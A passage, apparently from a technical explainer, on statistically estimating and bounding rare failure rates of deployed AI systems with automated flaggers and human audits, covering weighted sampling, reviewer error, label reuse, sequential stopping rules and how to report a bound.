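Here a is the number of audited failures that the judge flagged, and b is the number it missed. Of the audited harmless outputs, the judge flagged c and did not flag d. Of the unaudited outputs, it flagged F and did not flag G. The method picks the values of p, s and f that maximize this expression, while keeping s and f within set limits. An abstract on the same approach, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, takes the limits from known bounds on the judge's performance. The full paper instead computes them from the human labels, as 75% credible intervals with uniform priors.

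With 600 random checks and a million flagger verdicts, knowing the error rates exactly would reduce the standard error in the example from 0.112 percentage points to 0.0056. Getting the same precision without flags would take about 240,000 random checks.

The gains are much smaller in the paper's experiments, where the error rates were unknown. One experiment estimated how often a small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments, with a larger Llama model as judge. The constrained method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++, which would need roughly 10% more labels to match it. Splitting the comments into three groups by the judge's confidence increased the reduction to as much as 23%. For unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, the reductions were about 9% without groups and more than 30% with them, and they were largest when labels were scarce.

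None of this applies to rare failures. The paper includes a simulation of 10,000 verdicts from a judge with 99% sensitivity and specificity, where the true failure rate is 1%. With 25, 50 and 100 human labels, the estimates averaged 2.0%, 2.1% and 1.8%, about twice the true rate. At 100 labels, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 7.7 percentage points. Using the 100 human labels alone would give a typical error of 1.0 percentage point.

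A sample of 100 contains no failures 37% of the time. The interval for the judge's sensitivity is then the middle 75% of the uniform prior, from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the true sensitivity of 99%. In the shared example, whenever 600 random checks find no failures, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the failure rate is zero, which would make all 2,000 flags false alarms.

If the limits are wrong, more data will not correct the estimate. The paper proves this for the case where the operator fixes both error rates at assumed values. As data accumulate, the variance shrinks towards zero but the bias remains. As in the Rogan–Gladen correction, an error in the assumed false-flag rate matters far more than an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. Its effect is (1 − p)/p times as large, or about 1,330 times in the example. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-flag rate shifts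 the estimate by 0.0125 percentage points, more than twice the standard error of 0.0056 points.

Wrong ranges can do the same damage. Suppose the operator assumes a false-flag rate of at least 0.18% and a sensitivity of at least 50%, when the true values are 0.14% and 80%. From a flag rate of 0.2%, the operator would conclude that the failure rate is at most about 0.04%, roughly half the true rate. Running the automated flagger on another million conversations would not correct this error.

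The method also estimates the failure rate rather than giving an upper bound on it. The experiments measure the estimate's squared error, not how often a bound derived from it would hold, so they don't show that the method can certify that the failure rate is below a given limit.

### Labels saved when the goal is an estimate

For PPI++, the rule of thumb from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* puts the share of labels saved at roughly R², the explained share of the variation in human verdicts. For yes-or-no flags, the paper's formulas give

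R² = p(1 − p)(s − f)² / (q(1 − q))

This is close to sensitivity times precision when failures and flags are both rare and the false positive rate is much lower than the sensitivity. That product is 24% in the example and would fall to about 3% if failures were ten times rarer.

The paper's medical cases show the same dependence. In a comparison of the shares of two types of pancreatic cell, a model using 20 genes explained 98% of the variation and cut the required labels from 785 to 306. Melanoma was much harder, because only 1.8% of the skin images showed it. The best of three models cut the required labels by under 3%, from 1,334 to 1,296, even though it would correctly rank an image with melanoma above one without it 83% of the time.

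In the shared example, estimating the failure rate with a standard error of one fifth of that rate requires about 33,300 random checks without flags, or about 25,500 with PPI++ and a million flagger verdicts.

The 24% reduction does not apply to a zero-event audit. It would lower the number of clean checks needed for a 0.5% limit from 598 to 455, but a system failing at exactly 0.5% would pass 455 random checks 10% of the time, twice the permitted risk. R² measures how far the flags reduce the variance of an estimate, and the planning formulas assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. A zero-event bound depends instead on how likely a bad system is to produce a clean audit. The flags can change that likelihood only if auditors use them to direct checks to unflagged outputs, which in the example removes one check out of 598.

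## Choosing audit items by the flagger's score

Most flaggers give each output a score, such as a probability of harm, and flag the outputs whose score passes a threshold. An operator can also use the scores to choose which outputs people read, giving higher-scoring outputs a higher chance of selection. People then find many more failures for the same amount of reading. A plain count of those failures would overstate the failure rate, so the operator has to weight each one.

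### Weighting by the inverse of the selection chance

Let N be the number of outputs and πᵢ the chance that people check output i, which the operator sets before the audit. The estimate is

failure rate = (1/N) × (sum of 1/πᵢ over the failures people find)

A failure with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten, because the audit finds one in ten such failures on average. Over many audits, a failure with selection chance πᵢ contributes an average of πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the scores are, as long as every failure has some chance of selection. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The split audit of 200 flagged and 400 unflagged conversations is a simple case, with weights of 10 and 2,495 respectively.

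Suppose the scores also divide the unflagged pool into two bands. In the example, 18,000 conversations score just below the threshold and contain 100 of the 150 missed failures. The other 980,000 have low scores and contain the remaining 50 failures. People check 200 conversations from each band.

| Band | Conversations | Failures | Checked | Weight of each failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 600 | 200 | 10 |
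| Borderline | 18,000 | 100 | 200 | 90 |
| Low score | 980,000 | 50 | 200 | 4,900 |

A typical audit finds 60 flagged failures, one borderline failure and no low-score failures. The estimate is 60 × 10 + 90 = 690 failures, or 0.069%, which is close to the true rate. In about 1% of audits, people also find a low-score failure, which adds 4,900 to the estimated total. The estimate then rises to 0.56%, more than seven times the true rate, and that one failure out of 62 accounts for 88% of it.

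### How closely to follow the score

To minimize the variance of the estimated failure rate, an output's chance of entering the audit should be proportional to the square root of the failure rate among outputs with the same score. An output that is 100 times as likely to be harmful should therefore be only ten times as likely to be audited. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) derives this result and describes how Google measures the share of YouTube videos that break its rules.

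The difference is large in the example. Each row below spends 600 checks, and the last two columns use the true failure rates.

| Selection chance | Flagged / borderline / low | Failures found, on average | Chance of finding a low-score failure | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | 1 / 11 / 588 | 0.45 | 3.0% | 0.112 |
| Proportional to failure rate | 480 / 80 / 40 | 144 | 0.2% | 0.112 |
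| 200 per band | 200 / 200 / 200 | 61 | 1.0% | 0.051 |
| Square-root rule | 70 / 85 / 445 | 21 | 2.2% | 0.038 |

Selecting conversations in proportion to the failure rate finds about 320 times as many failures as a random audit, but the resulting estimate is no more precise. The extra checks of flagged conversations leave fewer checks for the low-score band, where each failure found now counts as 24,500 failures in the estimate.

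The square-root rule gives a standard error a third of the random audit's, but the operator has to estimate that standard error from the audit. About 98% of such audits find no low-score failure, and the estimated variance then omits the low-score band, which accounts for 77% of the true variance. With 200 checks per band, the usual nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in roughly 78% of audits, compared with about 40% for the two-pool split. Coverage improves because about two-thirds of the audits now find at least one borderline failure. Nearly all the intervals that still miss the true rate are too low.

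The rule also needs the failure rate at each score, which the operator has to guess. Liu notes that a classifier's scores are often wrong as probabilities because developers train it on data with extra harmful examples. The operator could instead estimate the rates from past audits. But if those audits found no failures in a score band, the band's estimated failure rate is zero, so the rule never selects items from it and later audits can't correct the estimate.

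### Measuring harmful content on platforms

For YouTube's rarer policies, most random samples contained no violating videos. According to Liu, score-guided selection more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the interval by more than 30%. Tripling the number of equally weighted violations would narrow it by 42%, so unequal weights probably reduced the gain.

Pinterest also uses scores to draw the sample from its viewing logs, and has done so every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, select items with a chance proportional to

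views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ sets how closely selection follows the score, ν does the same for views, and the small constant ε ensures that items with a score near zero can still be selected. In three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as with selection by views alone.

Dobi and colleagues say that this lift reduces the number of labels needed for a given interval width. They don't report by how much in production, and an audit can find more failures without giving a more precise estimate, as in the table above. Their published simulation is more informative. In it, 0.5% of items violate the policy, and scores average 0.8 for violating items and 0.2 for the rest. Choosing items by score then raises the violating share of the sample about fourfold and should roughly halve the width of the interval. Precision should improve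 in this case because harmless items still score 0.2 on average, which keeps the sample from shifting very far from the bulk of the content.

Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The audit with 200 checks per band has 600 checks in total but an effective sample size of 208. Using 208 would overstate the estimate's variance, since most failures have small weights, but it is about right for the upper bound, which depends almost entirely on the 200 low-score checks.

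Dobi and colleagues warn that a few high-weight items can dominate a day's estimate when violations are very rare. To cope with this, they use a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each policy area, with people validating a subsample, and they base alerts on a seven-day average. Most auditors lack these resources, and a team with 600 human checks can't average out jumps in the estimate the same way.

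### The card-fraud experiment

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what can go wrong. The study used 142,404 transactions by European cardholders, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. A model trained on separate transactions gave each one a probability of fraud. In each of 1,000 runs, every method could obtain the true labels for 2.5% of the transactions, about 3,560, and computed a nominal 95% normal-approximation interval for the fraud rate.

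The score-guided methods combine inverse-probability weighting with prediction-powered inference (PPI). In its basic form, the estimate is

(1/N) × [sum of all predictions + sum over checked items of (label − prediction)/πᵢ]

so the weights apply to the model's errors instead of to the failures themselves. The coverage was as follows:

| Method | How it chose transactions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
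| Pro-Active Inference | From all those left, favouring ones the model was unsure about | 64.6% |
| Sequential Active Inference | In one pass through the list, favouring the same kind | 82.0% |
| Prediction-Powered Active Testing | By its own model-based rule | 63.4% |
| PPI | At random | 92.1% |
| Uniform sampling without a model | At random | 92.1% |

Wu and colleagues suspect that confident mistakes by the model caused much of this. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Such a fraud can have a low selection chance, and therefore a large weight if it is sampled. Finding one raises both the estimated fraud rate and the estimated variance. A sample that misses them understates both, so its interval is too low and too narrow. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but the same mechanism operates in the three-band example, where the flagger misses a similar share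 of failures.

Rarity alone explains the random methods' smaller shortfall in coverage. A random 2.5% sample contains 5.6 frauds on average, and a normal interval around a count with that average contains the true value about 91% of the time. Coverage fell a further 10 to 29 points with score-guided selection.

Wu and colleagues had already adjusted the variance estimate in Pro-Active Inference upwards as a safeguard, because the original was sometimes too small. As a second safeguard, all three guided methods mixed in 50% uniform sampling, so every transaction had at least half the chance of selection it would have had under random sampling. If the 39 frauds had had only that minimum chance, a run would have missed all of them 61% of the time, compared with 37% for random sampling. Each one found would have counted as about 80 frauds, more than a third of the true total.

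On the seven other datasets in the paper, every method had close to its nominal coverage. An operator who tested one of these methods only on similar data would have had no warning of the inadequate coverage seen on the card-fraud data. Wu and colleagues sensibly left the card-fraud data out of their comparisons of precision, because a narrow interval is useless without adequate coverage. Even on the other seven datasets, Pro-Active Inference was less precise than uniform sampling in two cases at every labelling budget.

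### Floors on the selection chance

The usual protection is to mix guided selection with random selection:

selection chance = λ × random chance + (1 − λ) × guided chance

No weight can then exceed 1/λ times the weight in a random audit. Liu recommends a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. With 600 checks in the shared example and a λ of 0.5, one low-score failure can add at most 3,333 failures to the estimate, or 0.33 percentage points, which is still more than four times the true rate.

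A floor limits the size of the jumps, but it doesn't help when the sample contains no missed failures. The random half of those 600 checks has only a 4.4% chance of including any of the 150 missed failures. In the other 95.6% of audits, a normal-approximation interval is likely to be too narrow, with or without the floor.

Choosing λ from the data has the same weakness. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate with a model trained on little data, and guided selection was less precise than random selection. Their remedy tunes the mixture so that, in large samples, it is never worse than guided or random selection alone. But the tuning relies on an estimate of where the model makes errors, and an audit that finds no missed failures provides very little information about where those errors are. In a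 simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), selection guided by the model's uncertainty did best when mixed with a median of 75% random sampling.

The operator can also keep the guided selection and replace the normal approximation. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the betting intervals described earlier to unequal selection chances. These intervals are valid at every sample size, and the method stops relying on scores that turn out to be uninformative. However, the largest possible weight limits how much the imaginary gambler can stake. If 600 checks with a λ of 0.5 find no failures, the best upper bound from such a bet is about 1.0%, the same as from 300 random checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses similar intervals to audit wrong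 labels in datasets, but a margin of two percentage points is useful there.

### A separate sample of low-score outputs

A more dependable remedy is to bound the low-score failures rather than estimate them. The operator treats the low-score outputs as a separate pool, as in the two-pool method, and draws a simple random sample from it.

The bound is valid, but tightening it takes many human checks. If people check 400 of the 980,000 low-score conversations and find no failures, failures in that group could still make up as much as 0.73% of all conversations, at the 5% error level. Spreading the same 400 checks across the whole unflagged pool gives a bound of 0.745%, so separating out the borderline conversations hardly helps. Bringing the low-score contribution below 0.05% would take about 5,900 checks with no failures found.

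Score bands extend this to several pools, each with its own random sample and exact bound. They lower the estimate's standard error, as the table of designs shows, but can raise the upper bound because the bands share the checks and the permitted error. For example, 200 checks per band would typically find 60, 1 and 0 failures. If the operator splits the 5% permitted error into 0.1%, 0.4% and 4.5% for the three bands, the total bound is about 1.7%. Two pools gave 0.85% with the same total number of checks, because 400 checks went to the unflagged conversations, compared with 200 to the low-score band here.

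A few broad bands are therefore better than many narrow ones. The survey textbooks that Liu cites recommend no more than about five to ten. With broad bands, fewer items change band when engineers retrain the classifier, which makes it easier to combine audits from different months. For YouTube, Liu uses a version of the Wilson interval adapted to several bands. In simulations with five bands, this interval was slightly conservative, while the normal approximation performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000.

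### Making failures more frequent

Some methods change how a model's outputs are generated so that failures appear more often, then work back to the original rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's inputs, which are maths problems built from templates. In one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. The method learns to draw such values more often and then reweights the results. It needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling, though usually less than 20 times fewer. It assumes that failures concentrate on a few values of known inputs. Reichherzer and colleagues instead change the model. They reverse the effect of its safety training until failures are common, measure the failure rate and extrapolate back to the original model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs per measurement,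 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. This method requires token probabilities from the model before and after safety training. It also requires that the training affects the failure being measured and that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. Reweighting the altered model's outputs avoids the straight-line assumption but misses kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces. In one coding task, it gave about 1% of the directly counted rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it samples from a less safe model, which must produce the same harmful behaviour as the model under test. All three methods estimate rates for chosen prompts or templates, so an operator who wants the rate in a million real conversations also needs to know how often such prompts occur.

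## Audit errors that invalidate a bound

The guarantee behind every bound so far covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which outputs are drawn for the audit. It does not cover reviewers misjudging a conversation, labels already used to tune the flagger, or a model that has changed since the audit. When failures are this rare, small errors of these kinds can easily affect the estimate more than the real failures do.

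### Reviewer mistakes

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 random conversations from the shared example, of which about 2 are real failures. If they wrongly call 0.5% of harmless conversations harmful, they also report about 15 false alarms. The measured total is then about 17 failures, or 0.57%, more than seven times the true rate.

The exact upper bound from 17 failures is 0.85%, which is still valid because false alarms can only raise an upper bound, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out. But it is four times the 0.21% that the 2 real failures would give. The lower bound is invalid because it is 0.36%, nearly five times the true rate. A critic who relied on it would accuse the operator of failures that never happened.

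False alarms also make clean audits rare. With 600 random checks and the same 0.5% error rate, even a system that never failed would have a clean audit only 5% of the time. In the split audit, the 400 unflagged checks would produce two false alarms on average. Each stands for 2,495 conversations, so together they would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.06% to 0.56%.

Missed failures are more dangerous, because they make the upper bound too low. If reviewers recognise only half of all failures, a system that fails just over 0.50% of the time passes a zero-event audit of 600 about 22% of the time, instead of 5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari repair this by dividing the bound by a known minimum for the reviewers' sensitivity:

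corrected upper bound = exact upper bound / minimum reviewer sensitivity

If reviewers recognise at least 80% of failures, the bound from 600 clean checks rises from 0.50% to 0.62%. This correction alone can't give a lower bound on the flagger's sensitivity, because that calculation also requires a lower bound on the failures caught. False alarms among flagged outputs would inflate that bound, so the operator also needs a limit on false alarms or a reliable way to settle doubtful verdicts.

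A clean audit doesn't show how many failures the reviewers missed, but the operator can estimate this by planting known failures among the items. If reviewers recognise all of 36 planted failures, their sensitivity is at least 90%, at 97.5% confidence. If they also find no failures in 600 real checks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.61%, again at 97.5% confidence. Dividing that bound by 0.90 to allow for missed failures raises it to 0.68%, with an overall confidence of at least 95%. This correction requires planted failures that are as hard to recognise as the real ones, and those taken from the flagged pool are probably easier.

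The usual remedy for false alarms is to have a second reviewer reread the conversations reported as failures. Suppose each reviewer recognises 90% of real failures, and the second clears 90% of the false alarms among the 17 reports. About 1.8 real failures and 1.5 false alarms remain. However, the second reviewer also wrongly clears some real failures, and nobody rereads the 2,983 conversations that the first reviewer passed to find any that were missed. If the two reviewers err independently, their combined sensitivity is 81%, and the operator should divide the bound by 0.81. Having two people read every conversation, and a third judge whatever either of them marked, raises sensitivity to 89% but doubles the reading. The operator should settle the procedure in advance, because rereading positives only when an audit is about to fail biases the result towards passing.

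Reviewers and the flagger may also miss the same failures, for example because both overlook advice that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the planted failures but only 40% of the failures the flagger misses. After 400 clean checks of the unflagged pool, the operator would divide 0.745% by 0.9 and report that missed failures are at most 0.83% of all conversations. The correct bound is 0.745% divided by 0.4, or 1.86%.

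Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, simulated mistakes that three AI judges shared. On about 8% of items, all three judges responded the wrong way to a factor that influenced the human verdict. The intervals kept their coverage because human labels on randomly chosen items corrected for the judges' errors. But the method assumes the human labels are correct, so this protection disappears when the humans make the same mistake. It helps to hide the flagger's verdict from reviewers, as Liu and colleagues did in their audit of database queries, or to use a different kind of check, such as running the code instead of reading it.

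### Outputs that are not independent

Reading ten conversations from each of 60 users is easier than reading 600 from 600 different users, but it provides less evidence. If a user's first conversation is harmless, the next nine probably are too. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of checks per user and r is the correlation between verdicts on the same user's conversations. With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 600 checks are worth about 162 independent ones. If all 600 are clean, the upper bound rises from 0.50% to about 1.8%.

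This figure is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas a zero-event bound depends on the probability of finding no failures, which r alone does not determine. If users' personal failure rates follow a beta distribution with r = 0.3, the bound is about 1.15%. If most users never encounter a failure and a few encounter one in about 31% of their conversations, r is also 0.3 but the bound is about 1.55%. The approximation is higher than the correct bound in both cases.

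The larger problem is that a clean audit can't be used to estimate r, because every verdict is the same. The flagger's marks, which exist for all conversations, can give a rough estimate, but they include false flags. An operator who prefers not to guess r can keep one random conversation per user and ignore the other nine. This leaves 60 independent draws, all clean, and a bound of 4.9%. The bound holds however similar each user's conversations are, provided that the operator chose the users at random and each user has the same number of conversations in the population.

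The bound rises further when users supply uneven numbers of checks. If 30 users supply 18 checks each and another 30 supply 2 each, the average is still ten, but m in the formula should be the sum of the squared counts divided by the total count, or 16.4. The design effect becomes 5.6 and the bound about 2.8%.

Dependence between outputs does not invalidate a bound based on a simple random sample from a fixed list. If 200,000 users hold five conversations each, 600 random draws contain on average fewer than one pair from the same user. Dependence is a problem when people sample users, days or prompt templates and then read several outputs from each, or when the claim concerns future outputs that may share a source. Mandap and colleagues warn that shared authorship or a shared prompt lineage can invalidate the binomial model. The simplest way to detect the problem is to count the distinct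 users and templates in the sample and check whether failures cluster. Drawing a new random sample from the full list removes it.

### Labels that have already been used

Suppose the flagger misses far more than in the example, so that 2% of the unflagged pool, almost 20,000 conversations, is harmful. People check 400 and find 8 failures. Engineers add rules to the flagger that catch those 8, then reuse the same labels to calculate the bound. The remaining 392 checked conversations are all harmless, which gives a bound of 0.76% on a pool that may still be almost 2% harmful. The same thing would happen at any failure rate, because the engineers have removed every failure the audit found. Lowering the flagger's threshold until it catches every known failure has the same effect.

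Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's separation rule prevents this. It requires the operator to finalize the flagger, its threshold and the audit plan before anyone looks at the certification labels. People may tune the flagger freely on other labels and use unlabelled information, such as the scores, to design the audit. The audit verdicts may not influence which flagger the operator certifies, but they may influence which output people check next and when they stop, if the operator chose a procedure beforehand that is valid under such choices.

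Choosing among results is a milder form of the same error. Mandap and colleagues give the example of two independent tests at the 5% level. Someone who looks at both results before assigning the whole 5% to the more favourable one has a 9.75% chance of a false result.

The operator can avoid this by naming the candidates in advance and dividing the 5% among them, as when certifying several systems together. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, three filters send 15%, 30% and 38% of a collection to review, and people check 300 of the items each filter discards and find none relevant. The upper bounds on missed relevant items are 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection. If the target is 1%, the operator can choose the second filter, which meets it with less reviewing than the third. The operator could also change the target afterwards, because the three bounds hold simultaneously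 whatever the target is.

The rule covers the fact that an audit failed as well as the audit's labels. That fact becomes tuning data because it can influence the redesign. The operator can plant the failures it found in that audit in later audits to test reviewers, but it needs fresh labels unless it chose a sequential plan before the first audit.

Fresh labels keep the bound valid for a single audit, but the chance of wrongly passing a system grows with repeated attempts. Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly at the 0.5% limit, and the operator audits it again with 598 new checks each time it doesn't pass. The system has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%, the operator can allow a risk of 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, 0.625% on the third and so on. The first three attempts then require 736, 875 and 1,013 checks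 with no failures.

### Stopping when the result looks good

In a zero-event audit, an operator can look at the bound after every check and stop as soon as it is low enough without invalidating the result, provided that the first failure ends the attempt. The bound falls below the system's true failure rate only after a certain number of clean checks in a row, and the chance of getting that many is at most 5%.

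Continuing an audit after a failure can invalidate the bound. In the crudest version, the operator restarts the count after each failure and keeps checking until 598 outputs in a row are clean. A system that fails 0.5% of the time will always reach that count eventually, after about 3,800 checks on average.

A more defensible version keeps all the data. The operator recomputes the exact bound from all the results after every check and stops as soon as it falls below 0.5%. The operator can stop after 598 checks with no failures, or about 950 with one, and each further failure raises the number required. If the operator gives up after about 2,100 checks, where the bound allows five failures, a system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.5% has about a 13% chance of passing, instead of 5%. With no limit on the number of checks, it would eventually pass.

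The more repeated looks overlap, the less they raise the chance of a false result. For K independent looks, Mandap and colleagues give the chance of at least one false result as 1 − (1 − α)^K, where α is the error rate allowed at each look. With 20 independent looks at 5%, that chance is 64%. Successive looks at one growing audit share most of their data, so the chance still rises with each look, but more slowly.

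Repeated looks can also make Bayesian intervals unreliable. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* replayed 100 audits of Kenyan wildlife records with guided selection of records and 100 with random selection. It computed a 95.5% credible interval for species diversity at the 100th check and every 25 checks after that. When the audits stopped, the interval contained the true value in 96 of 100 with either method. But it contained the true value at every look in only 71 audits with guided selection and 53 with random selection. Someone who acted on an interim interval would have run a much higher risk of error than the nominal 4.5%.

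### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each check. In at least 95% of audits, every interval in the series contains the true rate, so the operator can look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. The betting methods described earlier produce confidence sequences because their 5% limit on the risk of error holds however long the betting lasts.

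One version, due to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and used as a comparison in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, starts from a working prior. After each check, the operator updates the prior and discards any rate whose prior density is at least 20 times its posterior density. With a Beta(1, b) prior and n clean checks, the upper limit is

1 − [0.05 × b / (b + n)]^(1/n)

The prior affects only the width. Unlike in a Bayesian analysis, the 95% coverage holds even if the prior is badly wrong, as long as the operator chose it before the audit. These are the upper limits from the counts at the 600th check:

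| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, audit size fixed in advance | 0.50% | 0.79% |
| Confidence sequence, Beta(1, 999) prior | 0.58% | 1.04% |
| Confidence sequence, uniform prior | 1.55% | 1.96% |

Allowing an audit to stop at any time loosens the bound only slightly if the prior suits rare failures, but a poorly chosen confidence sequence can loosen it a great deal. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin after n checks is √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ), where δ is the permitted error. With δ at 5%, the margin is 7.1 percentage points after 600 checks. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 3.4 million checks.

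The 2026 papers on sequential auditing mostly tested much more common events. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* estimates the share of wrong labels and chooses which records to audit partly by their predicted uncertainty. Gao and colleagues use AI judges to decide which items people check. The first four rows of the table show the median number of checks, and the other rows show the average.

| Paper | What people checked | True value | Margin (points) | Checks |
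|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* | Tags in news text | 1.2% | ±2 | 281 |
| | ImageNet labels | 8.1% | ±2 | 1,394 |
| | CIFAR-10N labels | about 17% | ±2 | 790 |
| | Kenyan wildlife records | about 18% | ±2 | 603 |
| Gao and colleagues | Simulated verdicts | 50% | ±5 | 620 |
| | Political leaning of articles (average score) | 52% | ±5 | 483 |
| | Misinformation in headlines | 55% | ±5 | 616 |
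| | Agreement between an AI judge and people | 62% | ±5 | 870 |

The lowest rate, 1.2%, is 16 times the rate in the shared example, so the zero-event formula above is a better guide than these counts to how many labels an audit needs when failures are rare. The results still show that stopping early can save labels without losing coverage. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the intervals contained the true value throughout the audit more than 95% of the time.

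*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* applies the idea to kinds of failure testers have not yet seen. The probability of meeting a new kind falls as testers discover more of them, so the quantity being estimated changes during the test. A run of discoveries at the start would also nearly bankrupt a gambler who had bet since the first check. The method therefore lets the betting restart, which gives tighter limits and earlier stopping in the paper's evaluations.

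Sequential audits also need a record that outsiders can follow. *SIEVE* (2025), a proposal for certifying code datasets, publishes a "Confidence Card" with the number of items checked, the violations found and the current interval. A third party can replay the sampling because it uses a published random seed and a fixed version of the checking program. Human verdicts are harder to replay, but an operator can at least log them in order so that nobody can drop a run of unfavorable results.

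### A new model, flagger or traffic

A valid bound on last month's million conversations supports a claim about how many people the system harmed that month, whatever happens later. The operator can apply it to this month only if they can argue that the system and its traffic have stayed the same, or can bound how much they have changed.

A change in the mix of traffic can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose 30,000 of the example's conversations concern medical questions and contain 450 of the 750 failures, a rate of 1.5%. The remaining 970,000 have a rate of 0.03%. If the medical share doubles from 3% to 6%, the overall failure rate rises from 0.075% to 0.119%. An operator who has bounded each group separately can combine the bounds using the new shares. This doesn't work for a kind of conversation that was absent from the audit.

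Mandap and colleagues give a general limit for their detector's false alerts, and the same inequality holds for failures:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + distance between old and new traffic

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two kinds of traffic. If it is one percentage point, a bound of 0.50% becomes 1.50%. The formula is correct but rarely helpful, because the operator has to justify a limit on the distance. Mandap and colleagues note that a small sample of new traffic can't establish that limit without further assumptions.

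A new model needs its own audit because the old labels describe a different model's outputs. A Bayesian prior can include the earlier record with reduced weight, but an exact bound cannot use it. Having the new model answer stored conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, tests only its next response to each one.

Replacing the flagger does not change the failure rate in last month's outputs, so a bound on that overall rate is still valid. However, the old precision and sensitivity figures no longer apply, and flag counts from before and after the switch are not comparable. If the new flagger's specificity were 99.80% instead of 99.86%, it would flag about 600 more harmless conversations, raising the total from 2,000 to 2,600 with no increase in failures. The operator can still use the old labels by sorting the labeled conversations according to whether the new flagger flags them, provided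 that the records show each item's chance of selection and nobody used those labels to build the new flagger.

If the system and traffic don't change, the number of flags per million conversations will usually stay between about 1,910 and 2,090. A count outside that range suggests that something has changed, but doesn't show what. A steady count is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a rise in missed failures doesn't affect it.

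Pooling clean monthly audits gives a bound on the average failure rate over those months, not on the rate in the latest month. Suppose five monthly audits of 600 checks each are all clean, and the months have equal traffic. Together they give an upper bound of 0.10% on the five-month average, which is valid even if the rate varied. If the system never failed for four months and then, after an update, failed 0.4% of the time, the average would be 0.08%, within the bound, but the current rate would be four times the bound. The fifth audit would still be clean 9% of the time. For a claim about the current system, the operator can use only the latest 600 checks, which give a bound of 0.50%.

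## Reporting a bound and checking a published one

Most errors that invalidate a bound can't be seen in the final number. An upper bound of 0.50% looks the same whether the 600 audited conversations were chosen at random or because they were short. Readers can judge a bound only if the operator publishes enough about the audit for them to recompute it.

### What to report

For an audit of flagged and unflagged outputs, a reader needs:

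- the written definition of a failure, with its rule for borderline cases and the date on which the operator fixed it;
- the unit, which may be a response, a conversation, or a user over a stated period;
- the population, meaning the product, the model version, the dates, whatever the operator left out, and whether the flagger ran on all of it;
- the number of outputs in each pool;
- the number that people checked in each pool and the number of failures they found, as whole numbers;
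- how the operator drew those outputs, including any unequal selection chances and any groups from the same user or template;
- who judged them, whether the reviewers saw the flags, and how many planted failures they recognised;
- the interval method, the confidence level, whether the limit is one-sided, how the operator divided the permitted error, and the stopping rule;
- every assumption that the audit did not test, such as a prior or a minimum sensitivity.

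Reports can easily forget to say whether the flagger ran on all the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case, disclosed by Anthropic in 2026, in which the company's classifiers did not run for almost a year on traffic from its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges in that traffic. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so anyone counting logged flags would have found none, whatever the exchanges contained.

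Kaur proposes a longer template for tests with written prompts, with 22 fields for each category of harm. Few laboratories come close to filling it in. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents described how much the test results depended on one another.

### A model statement and a misleading one

For the shared example, with invented dates, an adequate statement could read:

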